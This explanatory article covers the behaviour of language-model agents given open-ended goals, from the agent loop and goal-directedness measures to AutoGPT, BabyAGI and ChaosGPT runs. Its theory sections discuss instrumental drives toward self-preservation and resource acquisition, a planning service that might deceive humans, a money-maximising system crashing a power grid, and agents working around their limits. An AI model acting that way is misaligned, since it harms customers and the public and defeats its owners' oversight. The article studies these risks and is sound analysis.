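# How language-model agents behave when given open-ended goals, from AutoGPT to AI-run businesses

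## Open-ended goals and the software that pursues them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, sending an email or making a bank transfer, and other software carries them out. Since the spring of 2023, developers have given these agents broad aims, like running a shop at a profit or raising money for charity, and have let some of them work for weeks or months with little supervision. The question is whether the agents chose each step for its effect on the aim, repeated steps without making progress, or did something in between.

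### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot look in a fridge or pay an invoice. An agent adds software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results to it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request.

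Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for agents built on that company's Claude models, describes the same cycle and uses the word "turn" for each round trip. (Bolin uses it for the whole stretch up to the final answer. Here a turn is one round trip.)

A hypothetical agent runs the drinks shop in an office. Its prompt states that it runs the shop, has $500 and should make a profit this year. The prompt also lists tools for checking stock, writing emails, placing orders and setting prices.

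On the first turn, the model requests a stock check. The program looks up the figures and adds to the prompt that 6 cans of cola are left and 34 sold last week at $2 each. On the second turn, the model writes to a wholesaler for prices. The wholesaler quotes 80 cents a can for an order of 40 and 65 cents for 200 or more, and the program adds the quote to the prompt. On the third turn, the model orders 40 cans for $32, and the program adds a confirmation with delivery on Thursday and a new balance of $468.

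Only text passed from one turn to the next. The prompt on the third turn contained a stock count and a price quote, and the model produced a next step that fitted them. If the stock check had returned a wrong number, the model would have used it.

The third turn also contains a small business decision. Buying 200 cans at once would have saved $30 over five orders of 40, but it would have tied up $130, about a quarter of the shop's money, in roughly six weeks of stock. The order alone doesn't show whether the model compared these options or chose 40 because it looked like a normal quantity. An observer would have to check the run log, which records the agent's reasoning, messages, tool calls and their results in order.

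The scaffold is everything in the agent except the model: the loop, the prompts, the tools, the memory and any division of roles. Bolin calls it the "harness". The model and scaffold together make up the agent stack, and people always observe the behaviour of the whole stack. Anthropic's software sets no limit on turns or spending by default, but a developer can add one. In the documentation's example, an agent repairs failing software tests, and a cap of two turns would stop it before it changed any code. When a permission rule blocks a tool, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a shopkeeping agent stops ordering cola, therefore, the model may be confused or the agent may have reached a cap.

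A program that calls a model in several steps may be a workflow rather than an agent in this sense. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, who distinguish a "workflow", in which the developer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand, from an agent, in which the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A workflow for the office shop might reorder cola whenever stock fell below ten cans and use the model only to word the email, whereas the agent decides whether to sell cola at all.

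### Context window, memory and sub-agents

A model can see only a limited amount of text at one time, its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Because the loop keeps adding results, the prompt keeps growing. If the opening prompt has *p* tokens and each turn adds *k*, then after *n* turns the prompt holds *p* + *nk* tokens. With a window of 200,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens a turn, the drinks shop would fill the window in fewer than 200 turns, which might be a week or two of trading. The total amount of text sent grows faster still, with the square of the number of turns, since each call sends the whole history again. (As Bolin explains, reusing earlier computation brings the cost of running the model back to roughly linear growth. It does nothing to enlarge the window.)

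So a long-running agent has to drop something. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to stand for the whole, a process called compaction. In an early implementation, the model wrote this shorter version as a summary. If such a summary keeps "ordered cola" but omits "arrives Thursday", the agent no longer has the delivery date and may well order again on Wednesday.

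The other remedy is stored memory, text that the scaffold keeps outside the window and brings back when it seems useful. This came into use with AutoGPT, one of the first widely known agents for open-ended goals, according to *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, a post by LangChain, which makes agent-building software. LangChain's earlier agents had passed every previous step to the model at each call, which was no longer feasible for long runs. AutoGPT instead stored its steps as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and retrieved the ones nearest to the current situation. An agent can also keep notes in plain words. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice to developers, mentions a Claude agent that kept accurate tallies over thousands of steps in Pokémon by writing them down.

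Either kind of memory helps only if the agent retrieves the right item when it needs it. A wholesaler's warning from March is useless in October unless the search finds it or the model opens the right file. LangChain reported, on anecdotal evidence, that its standard agents sometimes forgot their original objective after a few steps of a long task. Today's models are far stronger than those of 2023, but they still depend on what the scaffold puts into the context window.

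A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents. Most commonly, one agent calls another as if it were a tool. The second agent, or sub-agent, starts with an empty context window, does its job and returns a short result. The shopkeeper could send a sub-agent to compare twenty wholesalers and get back one paragraph. This saves a lot of space in the shopkeeper's context window, but the shopkeeper never sees most of the quotations and has to rely on the paragraph. Developers have also built systems in which agents work as equals. LangChain's example is CAMEL, a 2023 project in which two agents with different personalities work together by conversation.

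### Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

"Order 40 cans from this supplier" is a bounded task. The agent in the example would have finished it on the third turn and said so in a message. The loop would then have ended, and anyone could have checked the result against the instruction.

"Make a profit this year" is an open-ended goal because it sets a broad aim without specifying the steps or when the work is finished. No amount of profit completes the task before the year ends, and an agent running a drinks shop could raise prices, find a cheaper supplier or switch to selling something else. Anthropic advises developers that a loop without limits is fine for well-scoped tasks but can run long on a prompt such as "improve this codebase". The loop stops when the model answers without requesting a tool, and with an open-ended goal there is no obviously right moment to do that. To keep the shop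 running all year, a developer needs a scaffold that restarts the loop, for instance by sending the model a message every morning.

Theorists were writing about machines with open-ended goals well before anyone could build one that ran a shop. Their central idea is the instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a wide range of final goals would lead an intelligent system to the same few instrumental ones. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists these as continued existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's example of a machine whose only aim is to play the best possible chess, which it could pursue by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

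The office shop is a milder example. More money helps the agent buy stock, and access to more supplier accounts, payment systems and customers widens what it can sell. Continued operation also helps, because the shop earns nothing once someone switches it off. The prompt mentions none of this, but it follows from the goal if the system can work out what would advance the goal and acts on the answer.

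Bostrom's argument concerns goals about the future, and Drexler stresses how much this leaves out. A translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, so gathering resources would be wasteful. The same is true of ordering 40 cans. The argument also assumes that the system chooses actions for their consequences. An agent that forgets its suppliers and repeats last week's email will not accumulate power, however open-ended its goal.

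It is also unsafe to infer a plan from an agent's behavior. An agent that hoards cash may be planning ahead, or it may be following a line in its prompt about avoiding bankruptcy. Drexler uses the word "tropisms" for tendencies that look like instrumental goals but arise from local incentives. For example, a self-driving car avoids collisions without having any plan to survive.

The risks an owner should guard against therefore depend on how the agent behaves under an open-ended goal. A competent strategist with a bank account and an instruction to make money might deceive customers, collude with competitors or work around its own limits, so its owner would have to worry about what it does unsupervised. A muddled agent's likely failures are unpaid invoices, duplicate orders and promises to customers that nobody can keep, and a spending cap and a better memory might prevent most of them.

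### Drexler's services and the reply to them

In his report, written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Drexler proposed that very capable AI would take the form of a large collection of services. He was disputing the assumption that it would be a single agent with goals of its own. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised the report under the same title (2019), defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service would create new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task people wanted done, although no service in it would have a long-range aim.

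Drexler thought this was safer for several reasons. Pressure to perform a narrow task well tends to remove whatever doesn't help with that task, including long-term scheming. Developers can test narrow components before release. And a group of services that compete with and criticise one another won't necessarily act as a single agent with a single goal. Shah accepted much of this but doubted that the arrangement would last. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once had overtaken systems assembled from parts, and he expected unified agents to overtake groups of narrow services in the same way.

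Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe individually, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also described how the combining might happen. Companies would remove chief executives who could no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, since employing them would be an expense with no benefit. The narrow systems would merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners might well give it an unbounded goal like "maximise shareholder value". By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Ngo also worried about the overseer, the service that assigns work to the rest. It would need broad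 knowledge of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods, and it is hard to see how such a job would stay bounded.

In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, imagined asking a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. He asked why the service being bounded would, by itself, keep deception of humans out of the plan. Shah conceded the point in part. He replied that the instrumental goals would then belong to the plan and not to the service that wrote it, which he thought was easier to deal with, though he could not really say why. Dai later asked what would stop someone from connecting a plan maker to a plan executer and both to the internet. Shah replied that nobody would have trained the combined system towards one long-term goal. He said its aims would depend on what people asked of the planner, and people could read the plan before the system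 acted on it.

Drexler concedes much to the critics. He warns that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and he names money-maximisers, agents that people build to pursue wealth without limit, as a particularly difficult problem. One of his examples is a system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit from a bet on falling share prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

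Today's agent stacks look much like what Dai described. Each call to the model is a bounded service in Drexler's sense, with one prompt in and one response out. The long-running aim is a line of text that the scaffold includes in the model's prompt at every turn. In 2019, argument alone could not settle whether this is enough to produce a strategic agent, but developers have since built such stacks and given them money.

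### The trials

| Trial | Date | Goal | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT and BabyAGI | 2023 | Whatever aim the user typed in | Real |
| Vending businesses | From 2025 | Run a vending business at a profit | Simulated |
| Office shops | From 2025 | Run a small shop at a profit | Real |
| Public fundraising and other open mandates | From 2025 | Raise money for charity, among others | Real |
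| Boutique | 2026 | Run a shop at a profit | Real |
| Café | 2026 | Run a café at a profit | Real |

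## Strategy, looping and what lies between them

An agent follows a consequentialist strategy if it chooses and revises its actions, over many steps, because of their expected effect on a goal. The word "because" matters. An office shop may make money because the agent worked out which prices would pay, or because the nearest rival is half a mile away, and the accounts would look the same. An observer who wants to know which it was can look for four marks:

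- Goal sensitivity: the agent's actions change when its goal changes.
- Investment: the agent accepts a cost now for a larger gain later.
- Revision: when a plan fails, the agent changes it.
- Persistence: the agent keeps the same aim through interruptions and lost context.

Goal sensitivity is a comparison of two probabilities. Let *h* be everything the agent has seen so far, *a* an action it might take next, *G* its assigned goal and *G′* a different goal. The goal sensitivity of *a* is

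P(*a* | *h*, *G*) − P(*a* | *h*, *G′*)

Suppose *a* is an order for 200 cans of cola, *G* is "make a profit this year" and *G′* is "sell what is left and close on Friday". A developer restarts the shop from the same point 50 times under each goal. If the agent places the order 45 times under *G* and twice under *G′*, the difference is 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86, and the order clearly depends on the goal. If the counts are 45 and 44, the difference is 0.02 and the order is a habit. This test works only if the action makes sense under one goal but not the other, since even a perfect strategist would check the stock under both.

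Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a related test. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of this, a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. Changing the facts while keeping the goal fixed is a useful check because a language model given a new goal might react to its wording without working out what would serve it. For example, the word "close" alone could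 prompt the model to send farewell emails.

The 200-can order is also a small investment, since it ties up cash now to make each can cheaper. If the cola doesn't sell, the agent can revise its strategy by cutting the price or stocking something else. Persistence is harder to attribute to the model, because the scaffold repeats the goal in every prompt. It would be better evidence if the agent set its own aim, such as saving for a second fridge, and still pursued it after being shut down and having its conversation history compacted.

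### Looping, derailment, goal displacement and local competence

| Behaviour | Definition | In the office shop | Missing mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | Repeating the same or equivalent actions without using what the earlier attempts showed | Writing every day to an address that returns the email | Revision |
| Derailment | Leaving the assigned task after a mistaken belief and failing to return to it | Deciding that the shop has shut, and no longer selling | Persistence |
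| Goal displacement | Pursuing a different aim, such as pleasing a customer, in place of the assigned one | Giving a discount to everyone who asks | Goal sensitivity |
| Local competence | Doing single tasks well without fitting them together in service of the overall goal | Courteous emails, accurate tallies and a price below cost | Investment |

An agent with a displaced goal may invest, revise and persist to win its customers' approval. It is not sensitive to the goal its owner assigned, so it keeps giving discounts even if the owner replaces "make a profit" with something else. An agent with only local competence does not invest, because it judges each task separately and has no reason to accept a loss on one for the sake of another.

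*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, counts repeated steps as a "step loop" only when the agent repeats them without justification. A shopkeeper, for example, has good reason to check the stock every morning. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of their successful runs and 59 per cent of their failed ones, so repetition alone would have been a misleading sign of failure. In MAST, the catalogue of failures used in that paper, repeated steps account for 15.7 per cent of failures and derailment for 7.4 per cent.

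### Hard cases

A thermostat passes a crude test of goal sensitivity, because it switches on the boiler when someone turns the dial from 18 to 22 degrees. But if an engineer replaces the boiler with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count a thermostat as an agent, although they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the change. They take the same view of most programs trained by trial and error, whose behaviour no longer adapts once training ends. A language model's internal settings are normally fixed too while it runs a shop, but anyone can tell it in the prompt that the wholesaler has doubled its prices. A developer has to test whether it then adapts.

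The digger wasp *Sphex* is the classic case of looping. She drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never changed her routine. Cognitive scientists often cited the story as proof that apparently thoughtful behaviour can be mindless. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the sources and found that Fabre had also described another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials, showing at least some ability to revise the routine. Later observers had mixed results, and in some cases the wasp has practical reasons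 to inspect again. One recorded loop is therefore weak evidence of how the same kind of system behaves elsewhere.

A chess program that searches ahead is a strategist by these criteria, but only within the game. It gives up a pawn for an attack, recalculates when the opponent makes an unexpected move, and would play different moves if its programmer set it to lose. If it is restarted mid-game, it continues from the position on the board. None of this requires it to understand anything about the world outside the game, and it will never try to win by any means other than chess moves.

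Language-model agents often have prompts that work like a clerk's manual, and any foresight in those prompts is the developer's. A clerk who follows a good manual can get the same results as a strategist. Suppose the manual says to give 10 per cent off to anyone who buys six drinks, and the wholesaler then raises its prices so far that every such sale loses money. A clerk who keeps giving the discount was never choosing it for its effect on profit, although the manual's author was. A clerk who stops, or asks the owner whether to stop, has some strategy of her own.

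A model may write an excellent plan and then ignore it, which *Diagnosing with Insights* calls "action mismatch". *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, which had to build two towers of roughly equal height from blocks that it could measure only inaccurately. The model measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them, ending up with a worse arrangement than it could have had. This is an example of local competence, because the model planned well but planning was a separate task from building.

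### Whether behaviour is enough

All four marks concern behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that behaviour of the right kind is all there is to having a goal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its materials and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of a thing's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs and desires.

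Dennett doesn't count a lectern as having goals, although it behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. The supposed desire adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. A plain thermostat barely qualifies. But he imagines adding to it until it chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. By then its internal states have so many connections with its surroundings that few other interpretations fit. This enhanced thermostat is similar to an agent running an office shop. Dennett also denies that goals exist only in the observer's mind. In his example, Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that a broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements, all with the same effect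 on the market.

Researchers who run agent experiments sometimes defend describing agents as having goals on the ground that it helps predict their behavior. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of honesty and confidentiality in agents, says that attributing a goal to an agent based on the first half of a run makes the second half far easier to forecast, but it makes no claim about mental states. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of such attributions as good evidence that the agency is real. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rejects that inference, arguing that the intentional stance is a tool for explanation and implies nothing about what a system really is.

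The rival view is that a model running a shop may produce what a shrewd shopkeeper would say and do in a story, without any goal of its own. Language models learn to continue text written by people, and people write a good deal about plans, deals and ambitions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this view with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model typically doesn't settle on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. The paper compares the character a model plays to that object, since many characters fit the conversation at any point and the range narrows as it goes on.

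Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had not yet been further trained to act as assistants, and they left open how well their account applies to models that have. They also concede that it offers little comfort. If an agent with email and a bank account tricks a customer into paying, the customer loses real money, even if the agent was only playing a swindler.

Still, imitation and strategy sometimes predict different behaviour. An imitator should do what shopkeepers usually do, while a strategist should do what is profitable. These are mostly the same, which is why the order for 40 cans was so hard to interpret, but they differ when the usual action is useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, which had to walk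 through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Its behaviour was guided mostly by the goal and partly by how keys are usually used.

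Arghal and colleagues doubt that behaviour alone can settle what an agent's goals are. An agent may fail for lack of ability, and one with a hidden aim may behave well while that helps it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that people can infer what a dog believes about unattended food because they already know that dogs want food. With a language model, both beliefs and wants are uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same actions. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these maps and plans. This is some evidence that the model plans rather than only copying typical moves, though the grid world was very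 small.

Accurate predictions are enough for an owner who needs to know what a shop agent will do next. The four marks test whether assuming that the agent is trying to make a profit predicts its behavior well, in both new and familiar conditions. They don't establish whether the agent wants profit in the way a person might.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have made the intentional stance quantitative. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to estimate from a system's behaviour the probability that it is an agent optimising something rather than a device that maps inputs to outputs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the degree to which a system is goal-directed. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it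 has a given goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation begins with a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score. The next step is to describe how agents of varying skill would pursue *U*. For a single choice, each action *d* gets a probability π_β(*d*) proportional to exp(β × expected *U* of *d*). At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. (Of all the ways of reaching a given average score, this is the most random, hence "maximum entropy".) One then finds the β that best fits the system's real choices. With *n* possible actions, and the average taken over those real choices,

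MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Random guessing gives each move a probability of 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. The best-fitting β gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probabilities given to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

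A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and avoidance is just as predictable. A shop agent that always made the worst possible choice would likewise score as highly directed towards profit, and only the sign of β would show that it was avoiding profit. Easy goals bring low scores. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent towards a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score fell, because more ways of moving would have reached the target anyway. For the same reason, profit in a shop without competitors is weak evidence of strategy.

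The method needs an environment where many different policies can be tried, and the computation may become unmanageable if that environment is large. A real office shop is a poor candidate on both counts. The score also depends on what one chooses to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that wants cheese tomorrow still wants cheese, and how to tell the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a margin. If there is a second mouse and each has to anticipate the other, the calculation soon becomes intractable. The same difficulty arises in a shop, where customers and suppliers react to what the agent does. The vagueness of goals matters less when a developer has written down two goals in advance and only compares behaviour under each.

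A low MEG score may also mean that the agent lacked the ability to do better. Everitt and colleagues allow for this by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model's goal-directedness is 1/2 if its towers average 16 cm when random building averages 15 cm and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses its abilities.

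The experimenters tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of them now several generations old. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, but the model could measure as often as it liked. Another was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a third, the model also had to carry out the building, with a one-in-five chance that a random action would replace its own and the same chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia would appear. The fourth combined the other three. The experimenters also tested the component skills separately, such as estimating the height of one block, and simulated how well each model would do if it applied those skills fully.

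Most models scored below 1, meaning they didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and prompt length didn't explain the drop. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

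Some of the shortfall may be goal displacement. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to finish promptly and keep answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals instead of the assigned one. They also found that the number of measurements is an unreliable sign of diligence, because weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop measuring the same block.

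In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model goes wrong in the same way each time. They run a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into squared bias, which comes from a consistent tendency, and variance, which comes from scatter between runs. Their "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. If the right price for a drink is $2 and the agent always charges $1.50, the squared error is 0.25, all of it bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it charges $1.50 half the time and $2.50 the other half, the error is still 0.25, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1. In their experiments on exam questions, programming and safety tests, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Low incoherence doesn't prove that a model is pursuing a wrong goal, since an agent with an out-of-date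 price list will also make the same mistake every time.

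## AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023

Looping became a common complaint in April 2023, when two free programs for running GPT-4 on open-ended goals spread quickly among software developers. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted the first version of BabyAGI on 28 March. Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) reports that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for new companies and wanted to automate the whole company. Two days after Nakajima's post, Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT. The project's introductory page, *Auto-GPT* (2023), describes a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth".

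AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later agents can finish far longer tasks. The two programs are still useful to study because their code is short and users published their run logs.

### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI works through a to-do list that the model itself writes. The original script had 105 lines of code, and its introductory page, *babyagi* (2023), describes an "infinite loop" of four steps:

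1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Send the model the objective and the task, with related earlier tasks for context, and receive a result.
3. Store the result in Pinecone, a database that retrieves text by similarity of meaning.
4. Ask the model for new tasks in light of the result, then ask it to put the whole list in a new order.

No step checks whether the agent has reached the objective.

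LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* gives the full prompts for the company's version of BabyAGI. The prompt for new tasks contains the latest result and the list of waiting tasks, with an instruction to add tasks that don't overlap with those on the list. It leaves out the finished tasks, so the model can easily add work that has already been done. The prompt for reordering includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks," so the model has to keep even tasks that seem pointless.

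To give the model a memory of earlier work, BabyAGI looks up the five stored results closest to the objective, but it passes on only the names of the tasks that produced them. If the second task was to find today's temperature range, the model working on the third task receives the second task's name but not the range.

According to Kahn, Nakajima's original BabyAGI did not act on its answers. If the task was to email a supplier, the model could only write about emailing one. Other developers, including LangChain, soon added tools.

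### A weather report

LangChain tried its version, without tools, on the objective "Write a weather report for SF today" and stopped it after three tasks. This is a bounded task, and the list grew all the same:

| Tasks finished | Tasks waiting | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 5 | A to-do list |
| 2 | 9 | A forecast of 55 to 68 degrees |
| 3 | Not shown | 65 degrees now, with a range of 60 to 70 |

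The agent couldn't look anything up, so it invented both forecasts. The model produced the second without access to the first one's numbers, and the two contradict each other.

Each finished task made the list four tasks longer. At that rate, 1 + 4*n* tasks are waiting after *n* are finished, so an agent that had finished 50 would have 201 still to do. The whole list passes through the model three times in each cycle, because the call for new tasks reads it and the call for reordering reads it and writes it out again. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written, as Xiao noted in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023). If a task takes 15 tokens to describe, keeping it on the list costs this much per cycle:

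15 × (0.03 + 0.03 + 0.06) / 1,000 = $0.0018

Over 50 cycles the list lengths add up to 5 + 9 + … + 201 = 5,150, so managing the list costs about $9.30, before any actual work. The first cycle costs about 1 cent and the fiftieth 36 cents. After about 65 cycles, the list and its rewritten copy would fill GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens. BabyAGI used the cheaper GPT-3.5 unless the user chose otherwise. Nakajima had GPT-4 write a description of his first version from its code. The result, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* (2023), lists the risk that the system might generate tasks faster than it completes them.

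Two cycles are too few to extrapolate from reliably, and in a longer run the task list stopped growing. For a second guide, *BabyAGI*, LangChain gave the agent a web search tool and a limit of ten tasks. Before each successive task, the list contained 1, 8, 12, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 6 items. Several of the lists break off mid-sentence, so a limit on reply length may have shortened them.

The objective this time was a short weather report. The first task was to make a to-do list, but the agent replied that San Francisco was sunny, with a temperature of 70 degrees, light winds and low humidity, which was already a short weather report. The program stored this reply and asked for more tasks. None of the agent's lists included writing the report, and it spent the remaining nine tasks on matters such as the average wind speed over the past month. It looked that figure up twice and got 3.2 metres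 per second the first time and 2.7 the second. The repeat seems to have come from the reordering step, where the model changed a search about the past week into one about the past month as it rewrote the list. The agent also set itself the task of plotting the "forecasted" weather for the past month. When asked for two graphs, it produced two sentences that referred to graphs.

### AutoGPT's format

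AutoGPT has no separate task list and works more like the agent loop of later systems. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. At every step, the model has to reply in a fixed format that contains its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own approach and one command. Corin, who described four runs in *Auto-GPT* (2023), first gave it goals about investing. Its opening reply, in shortened form, was:

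| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Thoughts | I need to find out the state of the financial market |
| Reasoning | Good decisions need up-to-date information |
| Plan | Search Google, then analyse the results |
| Criticism | The information must be reliable, and I should not lean on one source |
| Command | Google "current state of the financial market" |

After each command, the program returns the result to the model and adds the step to its searchable memory. Other commands write files, run code, create images or start sub-agents. The command for reading a website takes an address and a question, and returns an answer instead of the page.

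By default, AutoGPT users approved each command by typing "y", or the next 20 commands by typing "y -20". In continuous mode, the agent ran commands without approval. The developers advised against this mode because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". They also warned that AutoGPT might do badly in complex, real-world business, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

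### What users reported

Corin's investing agent searched again, for the best-performing stocks, and downloaded an article from Forbes. It then repeatedly tried to download the same article, even though it had earlier criticised relying on one source. Corin told it to look for mutual funds, and it went back to Forbes. On a second attempt with the same goals, the model wrote a five-point plan for analysing a portfolio and chose the command "do_nothing". When Corin asked for shares worth buying, the model repeated the plan word for word and chose "do_nothing" again.

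A request for something simple and healthy to cook went slightly better. The agent opened a page of quick, healthy recipes and ran its reading command with the question "Find a simple and healthy recipe". The command returned a message that the text gave no information on finding one. The agent searched the same site a few more times, then recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup and gave a link that did not work. Corin found a similar recipe at another address on the site but couldn't tell whether the site had moved the page or the model had made up the link.

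Many other users had similar trouble. Xiao described Twitter posts about agents that were still looping after a whole night. A user called insightful_clock complained in the issue tracker of a commercially hosted copy (*google search failed repeatedly*) of having approved 20 steps and come back to find 20 failed searches. The search tool may have been at fault, but a person would probably have tried something else by the third failure.

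Loops cost money because users paid for each call to the model. Xiao estimated that a step that filled GPT-4's context window cost $0.288, with four fifths of the tokens as input and one fifth as output. At that rate, a small task of 50 steps would cost $14.40. This is close to an upper limit, because early steps don't fill the window. The developers estimated that a full day of work on the project cost up to about $20, and Analytics India Magazine quoted a user who had "wasted $10".

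There were also success stories. Kahn mentioned videos of BabyAGI looking for sales leads, and people who had used AutoGPT to research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and debug software. Such demonstrations show that an agent can do a task at least once, but they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds, because people choose which runs to post. The complaints are also a biased sample, since they overrepresent failures.

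### ChaosGPT

In the best-known demonstration, in early April 2023, a user set up AutoGPT under the name ChaosGPT and posted a video of the run. Fox News listed its five goals as wiping out humanity, ruling the world, spreading chaos, controlling people through manipulation and living for ever. It ran in continuous mode and used GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

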